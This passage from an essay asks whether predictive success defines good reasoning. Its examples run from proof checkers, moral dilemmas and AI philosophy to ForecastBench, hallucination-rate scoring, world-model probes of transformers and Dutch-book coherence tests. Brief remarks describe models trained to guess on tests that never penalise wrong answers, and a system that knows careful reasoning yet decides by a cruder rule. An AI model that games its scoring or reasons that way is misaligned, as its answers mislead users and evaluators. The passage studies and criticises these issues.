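As a defender can point out, trust in proof checkers rests partly on their record, because programs can have bugs that people discover only by experience. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. The usual safeguard is to run several independent checkers, on the assumption that they are unlikely to share a bug. But a bug in a checker is a fault because it lets through arguments that do not follow from the axioms, and agreement between checkers cannot define what follows. Breitner responded to the bugs by building a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. People therefore need a standard for accepting proofs before they can score predictions about them.

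Predictions also offer limited help in choosing what to work on. Gowers argues that mathematicians need to judge how likely a statement is to be true, and how hard it would be to prove, so that they do not waste years on it. The unit distance conjecture shows the harm a mistaken judgement can do. A market could help by pricing both the conjecture and the statement that somebody will settle it by 2030, but those prices would not measure whether the answer was worth having. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on a million distant digits of π without telling anyone anything they wanted to know. Bloom judges whether a proof is important by asking whether it has taught people something new about the problem, and his answer for the disproof was "a moderated yes".

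Some statements never receive an outcome. If the published theorems are those of ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, no proof or disproof of the continuum hypothesis will appear. The price of a share in the hypothesis still approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1, but markets that meet the criterion equally well can approach different values. If one mathematician gives the hypothesis an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, no proof in ZFC will show which of them was closer.

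## Philosophy and ethics, where neither observation nor proof decides

Mathematicians who disagree about the continuum hypothesis still agree on what a proof is. Philosophers can also check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they usually disagree about the premises and have no experiment or accepted set of axioms to settle the disagreement. If predictive success defines good reasoning, it is hard to see how anyone could reason well or badly about philosophical questions.

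### A transplant and two boxes

A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save all five. Should the surgeon kill the visitor? Predictions are relevant to the answer. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, considers it unwise to compare only one death with five, because people would stop seeking treatment if doctors behaved like this. Suppose surgeons in one country did it 100 times a year, killing 100 people and saving 500, a net gain of 400 lives. If fear of hospitals then caused 1,000 deaths a year, the practice would lead to a net loss of 600 lives, and anyone who had expected it to save lives overall would have been wrong.

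Now suppose the surgeon will do it only once and nobody will ever find out. One colleague thinks it would still be wrong, while another thinks it would be right because four more people would live. They agree about who will live and die, so their forecasts will score the same whatever happens. A pollster could predict how many people share each opinion, but both colleagues could accept the poll's result and still disagree.

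*Newcomb's problem* is a question about the method of making decisions. You can take a closed box, either alone or with an open box containing $1,000. Yesterday somebody who is very good at predicting such choices put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. If she is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Supporters of taking both boxes reply that the million is already either there or not, and that taking both gets you $1,000 more in either case.

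A record of past games can show how good the predictor is. People who take one box do better on average as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time. But the record does not show whether you should compare those averages or compare your two options with the contents of the box held fixed. In a forum discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), one commenter was surprised that somebody could accept that one-boxers end up richer and still argue for taking both boxes. Another answered that the problem more or less states this, so the two sides can hardly be disagreeing about it.

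### Philosophy as a search for predictive concepts

A defender of the success account can say that philosophy is good only to the extent that it helps people predict other things. Ruthenis, whose essay won a prize in a 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, does not go that far but gives the defender considerable support. Ruthenis describes philosophical reasoning as a search for an *ontology*, a set of concepts for describing some part of the world. A good ontology is compact, leads to accurate predictions and works for almost everything in its domain.

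The theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston failed this test. Some materials lose weight when they burn, which suggested that phlogiston has weight. Metals gain weight, so their phlogiston had to have negative weight. Chemists kept adjusting the theory to fit results they already had, and it almost never predicted a new one.

Ruthenis makes the idea more precise with a proposal by John Wentworth. If you measure many small pieces of a spinning gear, the measurements are related, because finding that one piece is steel and moving quickly is a sign that the others are too. But once you know the gear's material and speed of rotation, you learn almost nothing more about the other pieces by measuring one. Good concepts summarise what the details have in common and leave the remaining details approximately independent. People can then study those details separately, which is why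 a physicist does not need training in economics.

This fits the history of philosophy well, since physics, economics and psychology all grew out of it. It is less helpful for judging philosophers who are still working. Ruthenis accepts that nobody knows what practical consequences a successful theory of consciousness would have, and that philosophy becomes useful only after several further steps. A defender of this view would therefore have to wait, perhaps for centuries, to find out whether an argument was good. Better concepts may not help with Newcomb's problem, because both sides already predict the same payouts.

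Ruthenis extends the account to ethics. People learn in childhood to feel that some things are good and others bad, without knowing exactly what these feelings respond to, and moral philosophers try to find out. For example, if stealing still feels wrong to you when you imagine a theft you would certainly get away with, fear of punishment doesn't fully explain the feeling. A theory built from such tests could predict how you will feel about new cases, and one could then summarise the values of a whole society.

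Ruthenis admits that an "ought" enters at this stage, because somebody has to decide how to handle conflicting values and whether to exclude some people's values, such as those of violent criminals. Ruthenis treats this as a decision about which data to summarise, but it can be the whole ethical question. In a slave-owning society, one set of principles might accurately predict the moral feelings of free people, and another set might accurately predict those of free and enslaved people together. Each set would be accurate about the people it covers, but that accuracy is no reason to live by it.

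### Trusting a good record where nobody can check

Another defence is to test methods on questions with checkable answers, then trust the successful ones on other questions. People already do this. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Nobody can check either claim. But ships that disappear over the horizon usually turn up again, and cameras in empty rooms do not record leprechauns, so the habits of thought behind these beliefs have a good record on claims that can be checked.

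Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to apply the same idea to future AI systems. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might rely more on intuition and another on simplicity. The developers would compare the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most successful one philosophical questions and trust its answers.

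Whether a good record on physics questions is a reason to trust a system on ethical ones depends on what the two kinds of question have in common. Suppose two systems differ only in how much they rely on intuition. The first distrusts intuition and answers 900 of 1,000 physics questions correctly, while the second answers 800 correctly. The first system then approves of the secret transplant and the second does not. The first system's better record would be a reason to trust its moral judgment if moral intuitions were unreliable for the same reasons as intuitions about physics. But physicists who give up an intuition can rely on measurements instead, whereas in ethics intuitions may be most of the evidence there is. The distrust of intuition that helps the first system in physics could therefore make its ethical judgments worse.

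Two systems might answer every checkable question identically, and so have the same track record, even though one assumes that only pleasure matters and the other that breaking a promise is wrong in itself. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that careful reasoning might only make beliefs more coherent, without correcting mistaken starting points. But they add that human intuitions go wrong through familiar biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem too big to picture, and they expect a superintelligence to be free of these.

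On every subject, people neglect scale, contradict themselves and believe what suits them. Someone with an excellent forecasting record probably does so less than most. You can trust her estimate of how many patients would avoid hospitals, and you have some reason to expect her to notice if an argument for killing the visitor would equally justify killing the surgeon. But her record gives you much less reason to adopt her view on whether killing one person is worse than letting five die.

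Bentham's Bulldog also argues from evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction, not philosophy, yet produced people who know some philosophical truths. General intelligence may therefore bring philosophical ability with it. One of their examples is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. They claim to know that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third. Philosophers who answer one half can claim to know their answer too, so the example will persuade only people who already accept one third. The leprechaun is a better example, but it is much closer to things people can check.

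Another suggestion is for philosophers to grade AI systems, which would then grade more capable successors, and so on. In a Forethought podcast, the host Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough. A small bias in each round could add up, with no independent test to reveal it.

### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, has a more general reason for doubting that methods will transfer. Dai thinks we understand how science works much better than how philosophy does, and gives the main evidence in the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*. Solomonoff's predictor is an attempt to formalise science, and logic and set theory formalise mathematics. Dai considers both formalisations far from perfect but knows of nothing even remotely similar for philosophy. People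 also seem to use different methods in philosophy, so Dai would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well there.

Dai worries that AI systems will become extremely capable in fields with checkable answers while their philosophical judgement lags behind. In June 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, released an interview in which Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether such a dangerous lag is inevitable. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai gives the welfare of AI systems as an example of what is at stake, because protecting it may require a good understanding of consciousness. Dai thinks some of these risks will probably remain unacceptably high without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades.

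Events in the autumn of 2026 seemed to support Dai's view. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, reported that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released on 6 October took an average of about three hours of computing each. Two days after the release, Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, wrote that there was still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. Strohmaier is still optimistic, and expects AI to help most in areas such as decision theory, where systems can formalise theories and search for counterexamples at scale. Elsewhere, they could work out which positions remain coherent under criticism.

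The lack of solved problems is weaker evidence of a lag than it looks, because philosophers rarely agree that a human being has solved one either. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that some journals have published AI-written articles. Philosophers' standards may also be changing. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars who increasingly recognised AI's formal competence while drawing sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their criteria because AI was starting to meet them, or they may have learned to tell fluent writing from good philosophy. There is no agreed test to help decide which.

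People who build AI systems for philosophy have the same difficulty. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) presents a prototype called Pensatura, which uses Lean to check formalised arguments, and asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success. Lean could confirm that the transplant is wrong if killing an innocent person is always wrong, and also that the surgeon ought to go ahead if one always ought to save as many lives as possible. Both arguments are valid, and the dispute is about their premises.

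### Replies to Dai

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is one more science. He says it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through many small contributions. If he is right, AI systems that can do the work of scientists and mathematicians should also be able to do philosophy. Dai asks why, if philosophy is a science, we understand it so much less well than the others. The forum post that sets out Williamson's view leans towards Dai's.

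Another reply is that philosophers need more contact with the world. In a discussion of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), one commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular feedback from reality, and expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had succeeded this way. The commenter answered that "Why do people do things?" is an empirical question, and that physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence about equally fundamental matters. This is good advice for questions about human motives, but someone could run a successful hospital for forty years without learning whether the secret transplant would be wrong.

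In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less worried than Dai about ability. Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced systems will probably be able to do philosophy of a kind that people would endorse on reflection, and is more concerned about whether they will actually reason that way. A system might know how a careful philosopher would think about the transplant and still decide by a cruder rule. Carlsmith adds that the problem could be especially hard in ethics if moral reasoning is unusually difficult to evaluate or specific to human beings.

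Dai and Moorhouse also discussed whether a good future requires people to agree about philosophy, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions let people with different moral views live together, which reduces the number of questions that anyone has to answer correctly but does not eliminate them. For example, whoever designs a parliament has to decide whether to represent the interests of animals, future generations or AI systems, and a vote cannot settle this until someone has decided who may vote.

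### Standards without predictions, or no right answer

Opponents of the success account can say that philosophy has standards of its own. According to Carlsmith, philosophers work out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases, partly by adjusting principles and judgements to each other. Suppose someone defines knowledge as justified true belief. You see what looks exactly like a sheep in a field and conclude that there is a sheep there. The animal you see is really a dog, but a sheep is hidden behind a bush. Your belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge. The example is a good reason to reject or revise the definition, although it does not help anyone predict where sheep will be.

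Examples like this show that philosophers can make progress without predictions, at least in finding mistakes. Such examples are less useful for showing which theory is right. Carlsmith notes that philosophers who carefully adjust their principles and judgements can still end up with different views.

That may be because some of these questions have no right answer. The commenter who recommended building a company also suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai took this seriously and wished more people would study it. The blogger chelsea (2026) complained that the Forethought interview seemed to assume moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Chelsea would rather ask how people with different preferences can agree on fair ways to combine them. She points out that programmers often find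 good-enough answers to problems they cannot solve completely.

If there are no moral facts, a success account omits no truths by leaving ethics out. But people could still reason badly about what to do. For example, someone makes a mistake in reasoning if they condemn the secret transplant when the visitor is a neighbour, approve of it when the visitor is a foreigner, and insist that nationality makes no difference.

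Moral truth might instead depend on what people would value after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog points out that claims about this would be checkable. You could predict what you will think of the transplant after a year of reflection, then score the prediction. However, a year in a strict religious community and a year in a philosophy department might lead you to different conclusions, and you would have to decide which counts as careful reflection. You could not settle that by scoring a prediction about each year, since both predictions might come true.

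### Applying the success account to itself

The claim that good reasoning consists in predictive success is itself philosophical, and nobody discovered it by making forecasts. A supporter and an opponent can use the same weather service, make the same predictions and get the same scores. By the claim's own standard, the arguments for it are good only if they lead to successful predictions, and they do not seem to. This does not show that the claim is false, because bad arguments can have true conclusions. But anyone who argues for it presumably thinks the argument is good, which seems to conflict with the claim's own standard.

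The logical positivists had a similar problem in the twentieth century. They held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition, or if observations could count for or against it, but their own principle seemed to meet neither condition.

Ramsey's approach avoids part of the difficulty. A proposal to use the word "rational" for whatever leads to success only has to be useful, not true. Psychologists could test its usefulness by teaching 500 forecasters to choose methods by their track records and another 500 to ask what the evidence supports, then comparing the two groups' squared errors after a year. If the forecasters who relied on track records did better, the proposal would meet its own standard. But they might do worse, perhaps because they kept abandoning good methods after a few unlucky days. The success account would then be a reason to teach people something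 else. Even a good result would support the proposal only as training for forecasters, not as a way to think about ethics.

Appealing to transferred trust does little to favor the success account over evidentialism. A defender of the success account can say that it rests on careful argument, which has a good record in science and law. But evidentialism also rests on careful argument, so the same record supports both.

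A defender of the success account could also count every true conclusion as a success, in philosophy as well as in forecasting. The arguments for the account might then be good by its own standard, if they come from a way of reasoning that usually leads to the truth. But nobody could confirm this from a track record without already knowing which philosophical conclusions are true.

The claim is safer if it is limited to questions that observations can settle. It then no longer applies to itself, and its supporters can defend it with ordinary philosophical arguments. This would suit Schurz and Hertwig, whose argument starts from a moral premise. But predictive success then no longer defines good reasoning in general, because the arguments for the limited claim have to be good in some other way.

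The evidence claim, that good predictions are a sign of good reasoning, needs no such limit. Researchers can test it, for example by checking whether people who forecast well are also better at spotting invalid arguments. It also leaves room for other signs of good reasoning, so a philosopher can argue for it without implying that their own argument is worthless. But observation does not establish evidentialism either, so evidentialists have to count judgements about cases, such as the historian and the forged letter, as evidence for it.

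## Judging a learned system by its predictions

If good predictions are a sign of good reasoning, the simplest way to judge a learned system is to ask it for forecasts and score them. But if the system was trained on much of the internet, its training data already covers most past events. Asking it in 2026 how likely a candidate was to win a 2024 election may only test its memory.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

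The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench that avoids this problem. According to *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, every question is about a future event whose outcome is unknown when forecasts are submitted. A program generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, from regularly updated figures such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. The drawback is having to wait for the outcomes, and a new system takes 50 days to reach the main leaderboard.

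The human standard is the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 in squared error, about a year's progress for language models, and projected a tie for November 2026. The tie seems to have come early, since the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system was from Cassi AI, and its difference from the superforecasters could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.41).

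Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces a final figure. The score therefore measures the whole system rather than any one model. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind such specialised systems.

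The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions from the latest systems. The Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it warns that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Contests in which people and programs answer the same questions show similar results. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest that summer, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville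 works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

On questions like these, the best AI systems of late 2026 are about as good as skilled human forecasters, though a few people may still be better.

### Copying the market

Some of this success may come from market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would do by copying that price.

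The Institute takes a forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline. The superforecasters' average error was 0.0830 on questions where the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The Institute then adds the market's average error over all the questions in the pool, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, takes the square root and subtracts it from 1. The superforecasters therefore scored 1 − √0.0596, or 75.6%, and Cassi's system scored 76.6%.

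Copying the older price would have scored 70.9%. The Institute's own test models typically scored 51.5% without the price, hardly better than saying 50% every time, and 68.1% with it, which is still lower than if they had copied it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than copying would have. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored higher, but after allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus finds that none demonstrably beat the market price from the day of the deadline.

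If we judge methods by their predictive success, copying a good betting market is a good method. The computer tipster in the football contest did something similar with other people's tips. But a score earned this way is weak evidence of how well a system would handle questions nobody has bet on, which are the ones people most need a forecaster for.

Scores can also change without anyone making a new forecast. In April 2026, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, put the superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' 80.3 had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The formula adds the market's average error to everyone's score, and that error had risen as the pool gained harder questions.

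### The cost of a wrong answer

Systems tested on ForecastBench are supposed to give a probability for every question, but a system that answers factual questions can also say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this on a set of difficult questions called AA-Omniscience. It defines a model's *hallucination rate* as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

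Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also depends on the effort setting, as Carbon's is only 4% at medium effort.

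Two imaginary systems show how the choice of score can reverse a ranking. Each gets the same 100 questions.

| | Bold system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 3 |
| Declined | 20 | 57 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 5% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 37 |

Which system scores higher depends on how heavily we penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, the bold system scores 50 − 30*k* and the cautious one scores 40 − 3*k*, so the cautious system is ahead whenever *k* is more than about 0.37. Somebody who can check each answer in a few seconds might reasonably prefer the bold system, while a nurse looking up a dose should prefer the cautious one. Schurz and Hertwig's formula favours the bold system if the worst possible score is zero, because the cautious system's low applicability outweighs its greater accuracy.

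*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for first place in accuracy, with 39% of their answers right. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions they answered wrongly, were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49 questions in 100 and Grok 4 on about 39, so subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives GPT-5 a score of about −10 and Grok 4 a score of about zero.

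Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question, since guessing can't lose points. A high hallucination rate may therefore come from training that rewarded guessing, rather than from a model's inability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Brier similarly worried that forecasters would game the scoring systems of their day.

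The hallucination rate is not a complete measure either, because a program that declined every question would score 0%. On the firm's results page, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the most right answers, at 79%. A model that got 79% right would be wrong on only about 12 questions in 100, even with a hallucination rate of 59%.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

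Better scoring does not help if the test contains only one kind of question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the seventeenth century, Kepler could predict planets' positions accurately because he had found that they move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explained much else. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a program trained only to predict positions would also learn the force.

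They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, so that each position became a pair of symbols, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict the next symbols. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. *R*² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

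Vafa and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They gave it the true size and direction of the gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and had it predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A very simple method, which looked up the two most similar examples, did well when they gave it the true masses, relative positions and velocities. The examples were therefore sufficient for a method that started from the right description of each situation.

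They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. The force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) in one and to sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) in another. Three of the five did not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

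These formulas show that the model's predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. They don't establish that the model has its own theory of gravity, because this kind of search returns some formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

In the first test, the model did badly even though the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference. This counters the objection that the test was unfair because a model that sees only positions has no means of working out the force. A heavy planet and a light one orbit a star in nearly the same way, so their positions reveal almost nothing about their masses. The researchers also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, each of which visibly moves the other. The resulting formula, *m*₁/*e*^*r*, was simpler but still wrong.

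### Respecting and distinguishing states

Force is only one of the things a model of the planets should get right, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a preference for some kinds of pattern over others. Because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no inductive bias suits every possible task, the researchers tested whether the model's bias suited the world that produced its data.

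The probe relies on the idea of a *state*, which contains everything about a situation that affects what can happen next. For a planet, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tune the model on many small artificial tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state, then look at its predictions for new inputs. When the answers are 0 or 1, the researchers measure how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction (*respecting states*) and how often two inputs in different states get different predictions (*distinguishing states*).

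For example, a counter starts on square 1 of a row of squares. Walk A is "right", walk B is "right, right, left" and walk C is "right, right". A and B both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state, while C ends on square 3. Each task labels every square 0 or 1, and a walk takes the label of the square it ends on. A system gets the labels for a few other walks and has to predict the labels for A, B and C.

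| Labels of squares 2 and 3 | Predictions for A, B, C by a system that tracks the square | Predictions for A, B, C by a system that goes by the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the examples given to the second system, walks to square 2 happened to end with a step left and walks to square 3 with a step right. Predicting the final square from the last move fitted those examples perfectly and still works for B and C, but it fails for A.

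We measure respect for states by comparing A with B. The first system gives them the same prediction in all four tasks and scores 1, while the second does so in only two and scores 0.5. We measure how well the systems distinguish states by comparing C with A and with B, which makes eight comparisons. The first system's predictions differ in four of them, so it scores 0.5, and the second system's differ in two, so it scores 0.25. We could not expect the first system to score more than 0.5, because two squares get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published figures so that 1 is perfect on both measures. Both measures are necessary, because a system that always predicted 0 would respect states perfectly and distinguish none.

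In the researchers' own version with five squares, the transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The results were worse for the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. After training on 20 million games, a transformer nearly always chose legal moves. But the training had not helped it to treat two games alike when they led to the same board. It scored 0.70 for respecting states, against 0.71 for a transformer without that training. For distinguishing states, it scored 0.62, against 0.84 for the other.

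Vafa and colleagues think the models tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. In a row of five squares, a counter on any of the middle three can move left, move right or stay put, so a system that confuses those squares can still predict a legal next move. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct Othello boards, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The model had been trained to predict moves, and mistakes like these had little effect on its training score.

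### Changing the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed how such models are trained, to find out why the planetary model had failed. They first suspected that the 7,000 intervals were the cause. The network initially treats intervals 3,000 and 3,001 as unrelated symbols, and has to learn from the data that one comes right after the other.

To see how well it had done so, they used a *linear probe*, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches some known quantity. In Vafa and colleagues' trained model, the best match to the true coordinates had an *R*² of only 0.86. The network's internal map was so distorted that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

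Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But to predict a whole orbit, the model has to base each predicted position on the last, and small errors accumulated until the planet fell into its star or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the model much better at recovering from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the version with intervals, regardless of the amount of training data.

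Even so, the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, and did not represent forces precisely. The last change was to limit how many past positions it could use. Under Newton's laws, two are enough to predict the next. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0), in units where the star's pull at that distance is 1. Its last two positions, 0.2 units of time apart, were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without any force, it would repeat that step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull shifts it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

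Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look inside models with short and long memories for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | *R*² for force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network was more like Newton when given two positions and more like Kepler when given a hundred. It predicted orbits better with a hundred, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. A developer who chose between the two models by their orbit predictions would have chosen the one that represented force less precisely.

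The experiment identifies plausible causes but does not quite show how to repair the original model. Liu and colleagues used a simpler world in which every star pulls equally strongly, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test. A probe can find the force inside a network without showing that the network would use it in a new task. They also set the limit at two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more. Someone studying an unknown law would not know which limit to impose.

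### The wrong standard or too narrow a test

Liu and colleagues conclude that successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the world. On this reading, prediction is the wrong standard for judging a learned system, since a system with a nearly perfect prediction score also produced nonsense about forces.

A defender of the success account can answer that the first test was too narrow. Nobody had scored the original model on forces, and it scored badly when Vafa and colleagues did. The inductive bias probe also examines predictions on new tasks, without looking inside the network. Newton's theory predicts correctly where Kepler's ellipses fail, for example when a spacecraft fires its engine or another star passes close by. A score that covered such cases would favour the model that works with forces.

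This answer fits the evidence better, because bad predictions revealed the problem. But it makes the success account harder to apply. The two measures of inductive bias test whether the predictions depend on the state, not whether each one is correct, since a few examples usually leave several answers open. Researchers therefore have to specify what the state is. They can do this for planets and Othello because they already know the laws and the rules. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify the state is a limitation. It is much more serious for elections or wars, where nobody has a complete list of what matters.

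Somebody also has to decide which new tasks count. The model that fits ellipses would suit an astronomer who only wants to know where the planets will be next year. It would be a poor choice for planning a space mission, but nobody could tell that from how well it predicts the planets' positions.

AI forecasters may have similar gaps. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as whether unemployment would rise if the central bank raised interest rates. He says the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

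He also says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, during the year. Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November. A single surprise is weak evidence of bad reasoning, as with the biased coin, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, and a good average score over all subjects can hide them.

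The Institute is now testing forecasts about causes with the computer game Freeciv, in which players build civilisations. Researchers can go back to a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, so they can score a forecast about either choice. They can't replay a real economy, so if the central bank leaves interest rates alone, they can't score a forecast of what would have happened if it had raised them.

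## Testing a learned system for coherence

Researchers can still check such a forecast against the system's other answers. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that the central bank will raise interest rates, a 50% chance that unemployment will rise if the bank raises them, and a 10% chance that both will happen. The first two numbers imply a 20% chance of both, so the three are inconsistent whatever the bank does.

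In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes evaluating language models systematically with checks of this kind. The checks use only the model's own answers to problems that a program can generate in large numbers, so they don't require outcomes, answer keys or human ratings. Andrews relies on *representation theorems*, under which a set of answers obeys certain rules if and only if a single set of beliefs or goals could explain them all.

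### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets, made at someone's stated odds, on which that person loses money whatever happens. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a finite list of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if the probabilities are coherent, meaning that one assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world could produce them all.

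Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. Someone who treats these probabilities as fair prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and pay back $1 whether or not it rains.

To measure how incoherent a set of answers is, Andrews calculates the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with stakes totaling at most $1. If the bettor stakes *b* on an event with a stated probability of *p*, the profit is *b*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and −*bp* if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The best plan here is to stake $0.50 against each event.

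| Bet | Bettor's profit if it rains | Bettor's profit if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 on rain | −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
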